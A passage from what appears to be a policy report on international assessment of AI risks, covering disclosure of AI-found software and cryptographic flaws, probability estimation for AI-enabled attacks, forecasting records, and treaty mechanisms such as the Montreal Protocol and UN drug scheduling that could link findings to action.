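But the number of known flaws is a very poor measure of danger. In this example, attackers would exploit only 200 of the 20,000 flaws, and a body that treated all 20,000 as urgent would give too little attention to those 200.

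A backlog of repairs is also dangerous because a collection of details about unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. If an AI company sent maintainers 1,000 valid reports a month and they could repair only 200, the company would hold the private details of 9,600 unrepaired flaws after a year.

Attackers could search for the same flaws with cheap open-weight models. The NCSC has warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years, and it wants urgent investment in resilience. Because the NCSC is concerned about long-standing weaknesses, most organisations would probably gain more from basic security measures, including installing available patches, than from the discovery of many more flaws.

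### The cryptography case of late 2026

Two findings became public within three days, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice-based cryptography, a leading basis for "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack posed no practical danger. The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) explained in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that it would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems.

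On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

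*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks since the summer, at least three companies, including Google, told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on code-breaking mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

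Accounts differ on whether the NSA then stopped the research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October and Google since November. VandeHei also reports a request but found it unclear whether every company complied. The companies' joint statement mentioned no pause, and according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026), the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December. It seems likely that the NSA made some kind of request, since several news organisations reported one and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly defended the government's right to make such decisions, but it is much less clear how much research stopped.

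Reuters' sources also described proposed rules under which the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work, and companies would limit what customers could do. It was unclear whether these rules would be binding. One source feared that some foreign cryptographers would lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

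Goldwasser accepts that researchers should handle a dangerous discovery carefully, especially if defenders need time to prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many skilled people have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts leave less reason for trust. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but others without that tie share her view. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that both large companies and independent experts argue that research controls would harm national security.

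The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a laboratory that turns a theoretical weakness into a working attack has created something worth stealing. But a pause gains little time. One of Reuters' sources said that it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Repair will take far longer, since even Anthropic and OpenAI need until 2027 and Britain's deadline for its most important systems is 2030. Goldwasser is therefore right about a general pause. A short pause on building a working attack from a known weakness would be easier to justify, if it had an end date and the laboratory used the time to improve its security.

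The vague warnings also caused problems. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even specialists struggled to judge the threat while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly, which would cost more and could take down important systems.

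### What an international body could have been told

No public account mentions a briefing for an international body, but Britain received one from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials feared having to rely on US intelligence agencies as the final judge of their own security.

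An assessing body could have ranked the weaknesses without knowing the method of attack, if it had known which family of cryptography they affected, roughly how much an attack would cost, how fast that cost was falling, who had checked the result and which replacements were safe. By 5 December, the public knew only the last of these.

OpenAI and Anthropic were best placed to supply the rest and could have done so in the autumn. They would have needed the US government's agreement, or at least confidence that it would not treat the briefing as a leak. It could also have passed on a summary itself. Britain probably could not have acted alone, because intelligence partners normally need permission to pass on what they receive from each other.

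An early briefing is risky because other researchers who learn that a weakness exists will know it is worth looking for. But keeping the weak part secret did not work well in December anyway. Soghoian recounts that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might concern a widely used type. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main families of current web encryption were affected. Both men may have been wrong, but advice about what to replace will always partly reveal what is weak. A body could expect to keep the method secret for years, but the identity of the weak part only until repairs began.

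### Ways to share a secret

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a deadline, whether or not a repair is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline stops a company from ignoring the report. This works well if one organisation can make the repair, but AI can find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them. If a small project receives 300 valid reports at once and repairs ten a week, it will have repaired about 130 after 90 days, and the finder would then publish the other 170 unrepaired. A 90-day deadline would be worse for cryptography, because a finding from the summer would have become public in the autumn, years before most users could switch to a replacement.

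Tiered access gives trusted people more detail or stronger tools first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit its Astra model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This gives defenders a head start, but someone has to decide who is trusted. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington deciding which NATO allies could use the most cyber-capable models. A country left out stays exposed for longer and may reasonably suspect that politics influenced the choice.

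A trusted intermediary can make that choice instead. Researchers led by Microsoft used one after finding that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past the software that DNA sellers use to screen orders. They told the software's makers, who improved it before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. A non-profit group, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to the sensitive data. This worked partly because only a few organisations had to make the repair. An intermediary for cryptography would hold far more valuable secrets, and rival states would have to agree that it could keep them safe.

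Governments can also receive a secret annex while everyone else gets a public summary. The American announcement came close to this, but its summary was too thin. Whitehouse's remarks were more useful because he distinguished the discovery from Anthropic's published research and said he did not expect criminals to exploit it. An international body should go further and let a few independent cryptographers read the annex and confirm that the summary is fair. Soghoian similarly wants governments to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

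For a weakness that will take years to repair, a secret annex held by a small intermediary is probably the best of these options. The body should still set a deadline for reconsidering what to publish, so that secrecy does not continue only because nobody has reviewed it.

### Why states keep flaws to themselves

An intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret so that it can read a rival's messages or enter its networks. The United States has a formal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh that benefit against the danger to everyone who uses the flawed system. Soghoian argues that the process leans towards secrecy. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products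 to a government ministry within 48 hours, which could give its agencies a chance to use them first.

Details of a secret flaw can also leak. The NSA had kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to infect computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

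A state that keeps a flaw is betting that nobody else will find it. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that someone does so for a given flaw within three years is

1 − 0.943³ ≈ 16%.

If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 30%, the chance of rediscovery within three years would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which would make the bet a bad one for most flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic made their cryptographic discoveries separately within the same few months. This suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common, although the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

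This practice damages trust in a joint assessment because every government knows that the others may be doing it. A government that reports no knowledge of a weakness may be exploiting it, and one that asks for a delay may want more time to do so. Other members then have a reason to hold back their own findings. The assessment could thoroughly cover the weaknesses that no state wants to use but omit nearly all the others.

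The body can reduce the problem by taking reports directly from companies and researchers, and by telling whoever can fix the flaw at the same time as it tells governments. The NSA's proposed first look would do the opposite. It would also help if civilian agencies represented their governments. Soghoian argues, for example, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology should speak for the United States on encryption. That would be harder for Britain, whose NCSC is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. No procedure will make a state disclose a flaw it values highly, so the body should never treat its members' silence as evidence that a system is safe.

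## Estimating likelihood, severity and confidence

An assessing body that has test results, incident reports and a ranked list of vulnerabilities still has to tell governments how likely a particular harm is, how bad it would be and how far to trust the estimate. Intelligence services and dangerous industries such as nuclear power have methods for this, and researchers have begun to try them on AI. So far the methods are most useful for showing which assumption an estimate depends on. The numerical estimates are rough, and many go out of date within months.

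### Breaking a threat into steps

"AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure" is too vague a threat to estimate, so an assessor can instead estimate the likelihood of a precise event, such as a criminal group using a frontier model to cut off a large city's electricity for more than a day within the next year. The assessor lists the steps the attackers must complete and estimates the chance of each, assuming they have completed the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the chance that one attempt succeeds.

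| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the company's network | 20% | 40% | Capability evaluations |
| Move through it unnoticed | 25% | 25% | Incident reports |
| Take over the control system | 20% | 40% | Vulnerability reports |
| Keep the power off for over a day | 50% | 50% | Past blackouts |
| Complete all four | 0.5% | 2% | |

AI doubles the chance at two of the steps, so an attempt becomes four times as likely to succeed. If criminals make ten attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all ten fail:

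without AI: 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

with AI: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

This treats the attempts as independent. If all ten relied on the same flaw in the same equipment, they would succeed or fail together, and the yearly chance with AI would be only about 2%.

The number of attempts is hard to establish because companies hide attacks and often fail to notice the unsuccessful ones. If the number is between 3 and 30, the yearly chance with AI is between about 6% and 45%. The success rate is also uncertain, so the next table uses rates from 1% to 4%.

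| Attempts a year | 1% succeed | 2% succeed | 4% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 71% |

Suppose the assessor can determine either the success rate or the number of attempts, but not both. Learning that the success rate is 2% would still leave a range of about 40 percentage points, whereas learning that there are ten attempts would leave about 24. Better reporting of attempted attacks is therefore more useful here than another capability evaluation, which could only improve the estimate of the success rate. The choice also depends on the cost of each option and on whether any plausible answer would change what the government does.

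Severity estimates also need a range. Suppose nine in ten successful attacks would cost $100 million each and the tenth would cost $10 billion. The average, $1.09 billion, describes neither kind of attack well, so the assessment should report both costs.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Nobody has measured most of these chances, so assessors have to ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior expert.

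Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran such a study on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers at a workshop led by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and then revised their estimates.

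The work was slow because each expert had to give 50 estimates in each round. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success. Capability evaluations do little to settle disagreements about these quantities.

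In a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts' estimates for five risks exceeded 10%.

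These survey figures are very hard to use as probabilities. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories overlap, so the combined figure is probably lower, but it cannot be below 21.5%, the highest estimate for a single risk. A government could read the same survey as implying a chance of anywhere from about 20% to about 85%.

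The definition of catastrophe adds to the problem. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or social harm on a comparable scale. Treating the first two as equal values a life at $100,000, far less than rich countries' governments usually do. A loss of $100 billion is also not extraordinary in this field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues describe the survey's results as expert beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. The survey is better evidence of which risks worry experts most than of how likely any of them is.

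### What the risk models have found

Murray and colleagues, many of them at the research group SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model combined the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. The team described the steps of an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Experts estimated how each factor would change as AI scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. The team then ran a computer simulation that repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

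Human experts assessed only one of the nine models. For all nine, the team also used a language model playing five experts. In the ransomware case, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower, and it predicted a much smaller rise in total losses. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth, but a government that relied on the language model, the cheaper method, would have been less worried.

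In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses, most of all for phishing. Expected losses fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder such skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the average, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so these models do not identify one unknown that an assessor should reduce first.

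Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and those numbers are now old. About a year after the team ran its models, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest cyber range in every run. Their method is fairly easy to update with new results like this because it uses Bayesian networks, in which changing one probability updates those that depend on it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, and it argues for numerical limits on risk even when the numbers are uncertain, because otherwise nobody can tell when a limit is near.

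Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm for each route in much the same way as Murray and colleagues. They then subtract the harm expected without AI and adjust for how the developer releases the model. The adjustment is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. They found the approach workable for cyberattacks, although they chose most of the input values themselves as illustrations. The starting estimate of losses is also uncertain. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the worldwide estimate.

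For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate, but others have asked experts for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median of 46 experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, or 0.4% if companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA sellers to screen their orders.

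Most of the experts expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, this raised the yearly risk to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, later put a similar question to 77 superforecasters and specialists, who did not accept this increase and gave a median answer of 0.3%, the same as before.

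A laboratory trial suggests they may have been right to discount the test. The trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecast for the AI group had been 27%. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk to 0.2%. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about models from late 2026.

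### Words for likelihood and a separate rating for confidence

Intelligence services usually report likelihood in words, because an exact number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. But one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) therefore assigns each phrase a range of probabilities.

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
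|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A scale like this would help an international body because the numerical ranges mean the same thing in every language. But it works badly for rare disasters. The hypothetical blackout, at 18%, is "highly unlikely", even though AI has made it nearly four times as likely. Yearly epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% are both a "remote chance", so the wording would not show a fivefold increase. For severe harms, the body should print the number and its range beside the phrase and say how much the estimate has changed.

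Confidence is separate from likelihood. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in an estimate that a secretive government has a 50% chance of using a certain weapon. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain what causes the remaining doubt and, where possible, what would reduce it.

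A research paper from the US National Intelligence University reports that these ratings confuse both readers and analysts, partly because the same factors affect likelihood and confidence, and partly because agencies define the levels differently. The explanation for a rating is therefore more useful than the rating itself. Under the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. For the invented blackout, an assessment could read: "The blackout is highly unlikely in the next 12 months (about 18%, range 6% to 45%). Confidence is low because the number of attempts is unknown. Confidence would rise if electricity companies reported failed attacks."

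### Ratings without probabilities

The World Internet Conference study, published in November 2026, gives short judgements of evidence and severity for five areas of risk, but no probabilities. The judgements combine model tests, incident records and expert opinion.

| Risk area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast; strong for fraud and cyberattacks | Substantial harm already |
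| Information integrity | False content still spreading; detection unreliable | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses; growing danger of failure and overreliance | Increasing, with potentially significant effects |
| Social cognition and structure | Effects on work and education still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mostly tests and expert opinion | Some harm emerging; consequences could be severe |

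Keeping the two columns separate is sensible because it lets readers see that a danger may be grave even where the evidence is thin. Rival governments would probably also agree more easily on "substantial" than on 18%. But the severity column mixes past harm with possible future harm, and the study gives no likelihood for any area. Its ratings would be almost impossible to show wrong later.

The study then sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences, again without numerical cut-offs. It recommends rapid containment for urgent but local harms and long-term monitoring for slow, widespread ones. If harm could be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release and a way to intervene afterwards. The OECD's media-based monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, but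 the study warns that more news stories do not necessarily mean more incidents.

### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered forecasting questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

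In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
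|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
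| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found experts more optimistic about the mathematics problems than the researchers in the table, but still cautious. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

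Some forecasts overestimated AI's progress or effects. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%. The laboratory trial found that AI helped beginners much less than forecasters had expected, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted little effect so far on employment and economic output.

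Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI's performance in tests, but they have not consistently underestimated its effects in the world. A threat assessment needs both kinds of forecast, and raising every estimate of harm because test scores rose sooner than expected would be an overcorrection. Todd's scoring is also informal and relies heavily on mathematics, programming and revenue, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts of attacks.

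Judgements of AI capability have gone out of date quickly. AI passed Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 a year early and reached the three-hour mark on software tasks eight months early. It would be sensible to give each part of an estimate its own review date. The chance that a model helps attackers at a given step might need review every three months, or sooner if a clearly stronger model appears. An estimate of how many groups want to attack could last a year, and an estimate of the cost of a blackout could last several years.

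Repeating the same questions also shows how opinion moves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel that had answered a question about AI's effect on society in the summer of 2025 answered it again in 2026. Frequent updates are becoming easier, because AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). The paper lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and a threat assessment consists largely of conditional questions, such as how much the risk would rise if a developer released a certain model. An assessor should also avoid asking a developer's own model how dangerous that developer's products are.

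### Can anyone put a probability on something unprecedented?

Critics object that such numbers have no sound basis when nothing similar has ever happened. There have been no AI-caused pandemics from which to calculate a rate, so an expert's 2% may reflect little more than unease. Evidence on long-range forecasts supports this objection. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and superforecasters four months and an incentive to persuade each other, but neither group changed the other's estimates much. In a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A simple average of the two is about 10% and a geometric average is about 1.5%, but neither figure represents what either group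 believes.

The objection is strong against estimates for the rest of the century but much weaker against an estimate of next year's cyberattacks, where assessors have data for several of the steps. New evidence can also reduce disagreement among forecasters where argument alone did not. The people Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a much narrower range of estimates for biological risk after seeing the laboratory trial's results and each other's forecasts. A government also has to decide about a model whether or not it has a numerical estimate of the risk. If it allows a release without one, it is still judging the risk acceptable, but nobody can examine the reasoning.

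A range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, but a range of 0.1% to 20% gives a minister little help. When the evidence is this poor, the assessing body can describe a few scenarios in detail without assigning probabilities and ask which safeguards would help in most of them. It can also use the model to identify missing evidence instead of producing a number, as Anterola and colleagues did for biology.

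The body should also record dissent in detail. The UN's scientific panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus, but readers cannot tell from the general disclaimer in its preliminary report who disagreed or about what. A useful dissent gives the minority's estimate, its reasons and what would change its mind. The institute's exercise is a good model for the last of these. Its 22 participants worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views the most.

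Finally, a separate team can argue against the draft estimate before publication. The team looks for overlooked defences if the estimate is high and overlooked routes to harm if it is low. Israel's military intelligence created a unit to do this after failing to foresee the attack of October 1973. The team needs the same evidence as the assessors, who should have to answer its arguments in writing because they could otherwise ignore them.

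### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

False precision is the easiest fault to spot. If an assessment puts the chance of the hypothetical blackout at 18.3%, but changing the number of attempts from 10 to 12 raises it to about 22%, the decimal place is meaningless. An average without the spread of opinions behind it is also a warning sign, as is a probability with no time period.

Softened wording is harder for outsiders to detect. If diplomats change "likely" to "realistic possibility", they lower the stated chance from 55–75% to below 50%, perhaps without any new evidence. The body should keep the experts' version and publish the reason for each change to a probability phrase.

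The most damaging fault is never checking old estimates. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a year passes without a blackout, a forecaster who said 18% scores 0.032 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025. This one result shows very little about who is the better forecaster, because both thought a blackout was unlikely.

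Assessors can build a useful record of their accuracy sooner by attaching short-term predictions to each estimate, such as how many attempted attacks electricity companies will report by June or whether the next model will pass a particular test. A body that made several dozen of these predictions could publish a meaningful accuracy score within a year. Governments should ask to see that score before they rely on the body's estimates of rarer and more serious events.

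## Deciding in advance what a finding triggers

An estimate of risk has no effect until a government or company acts on it. When the UN's AI panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait and said that nobody could claim ignorance any longer (UN News, 2026). But the panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and no government had committed to a specific response if the panel's findings were bad. Governments can make such commitments more easily before a finding is published, because they do not yet know whose companies it will hurt.

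Under an automatic trigger, the strictest kind of commitment, governments agree in advance on a response that follows as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold. This is fast, companies can plan for it, and nobody has to bargain during a crisis. However, governments must choose the threshold before they know the case, so they tend to accept only mild consequences. Alternatively, experts can recommend a measure and governments can vote on it. Voting leaves room for judgement, and governments are more likely to obey a rule they adopted themselves, but it takes longer and a bloc can vote down the experts' recommendation. A third option is for experts to give advice that governments may ignore. Governments agree to this most readily, and the experts have less reason to soften their conclusions, but the advice may have no effect.

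Governments have used votes for ozone and drugs, advice for epidemics, and something close to an automatic trigger for hunger.

### Votes on ozone and drugs

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has required its members since 1990 to review their limits on these chemicals at least every four years, with help from expert panels convened at least a year beforehand. Members can then tighten the limits on any listed chemical, which the treaty calls an adjustment. A proposal must circulate for six months before members decide on it. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

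Members soon used this power. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. Adjustments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996, as DeSombre (2000) recounts in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. She considers the procedure remarkable because it avoids slow ratification and does not let states opt out.

Governments still bargained hard over the experts' findings. In September 2007 the treaty's technical panel recommended a faster end to HCFCs, a group of chemicals that had replaced CFCs. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), nine countries put forward six proposals, Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic, and China pointed to the lack of alternatives. A smaller group negotiated in private from Tuesday until Friday evening. Developed countries brought their deadline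 forward from 2030 to 2020 and developing countries from 2040 to 2030, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. In return, developing countries got a later baseline for measuring their cuts and a promise of enough money to pay for them.

The findings mattered because they were reported directly to a meeting that could bind its members, and because a fund helped poorer countries comply. Industry also had reasons to cooperate. DeSombre explains that American manufacturers faced strict rules at home, wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and could sell the substitutes. She warns that the case was unusually favourable because the chemicals were specific and the scientific doubts were fairly easy to settle.

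Frontier AI has no such substitute. The same ability lets a model find software flaws for both attackers and defenders, so a company cannot simply sell a version without it. Adjustments also cover only chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By September 1999, only 99 of the Protocol's 170 members had joined the 1992 amendments. An AI agreement that listed particular models would constantly need amending, so it should list broad types of ability instead.

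The voting rule would also be difficult to copy. Until 1990, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An equivalent AI rule based on computing power would give the United States a veto, because it has about three-quarters of the leading supercomputers' capacity. Without such weighting, other countries could outvote the United States, and it would probably refuse to join.

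In international drug control, the World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the scientific evidence on a substance and may recommend controlling it. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, then votes on the recommendation. A simple majority is enough under the 1961 drug treaty, but the 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances requires two-thirds.

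The procedure works smoothly for new drugs that few governments want to defend. WHO (2026) reported that the experts met in October 2025 and that the Commission agreed in March 2026 to control all three substances they had proposed. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) gives the start dates as 29 May for the two synthetic opioids and 25 November for the third substance, a synthetic cannabinoid, about seven and 13 months after the experts met.

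The decision on cannabis was much harder. The WHO recommended changes to its status in January 2019, and the Commission repeatedly put off a decision. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) records that on 2 December 2020, almost two years later, the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule but keep it under international control. The other five recommendations failed, one of them by 43 votes to six. Russia had organised a bloc that included 15 voting members to oppose any change, according to the Transnational Institute's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy*.

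The WHO's findings had influence because the drug treaties gave the WHO a formal role and attached known controls to each schedule. But the Commission followed the experts most readily when no powerful member had much to lose. Frontier models are valuable to large companies and to armed forces, so votes on them would probably look more like the cannabis vote.

Governments may also try to influence the recommendation itself. In 2025 the WHO's expert committee advised leaving coca leaf under strict control, so the Commission did not have to vote on it. Jelsma and Walsh, who want the leaf removed from the schedule, argue in *Coca Chronicles* that statements by the United States, France and Peru influenced the committee. They object that the WHO's own evidence review had found no meaningful public health harm from the leaf. The WHO's stated reason was that traffickers can cheaply and easily turn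 the leaf into cocaine. That is a reasonable concern, and a similar one applies to an open-weight model that is harmless as released but easy to retrain for harmful uses. An AI treaty should say whether such a model counts as dangerous, so that experts do not have to settle a political question.

A drug is easier to classify than a model, because a molecule has the same effects wherever someone tests it, while a model's abilities depend on its tools and the number of attempts it gets. Even so, chemists create new drugs faster than the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can control them, and AI developers replace their products faster still. At the Commission's December 2025 session, summarised in CND Blog's *CND reconvened 68th session* (2025), a speaker credited it with controlling 89 new substances on the WHO's advice, but UN monitors were already following 168 new synthetic opioids.

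### Alarms for epidemics and hunger

The process for declaring an international health emergency starts with a government's notification or another report. The WHO's director-general then convenes experts for advice and decides alone whether to declare one. A declaration comes with non-binding recommendations to governments.

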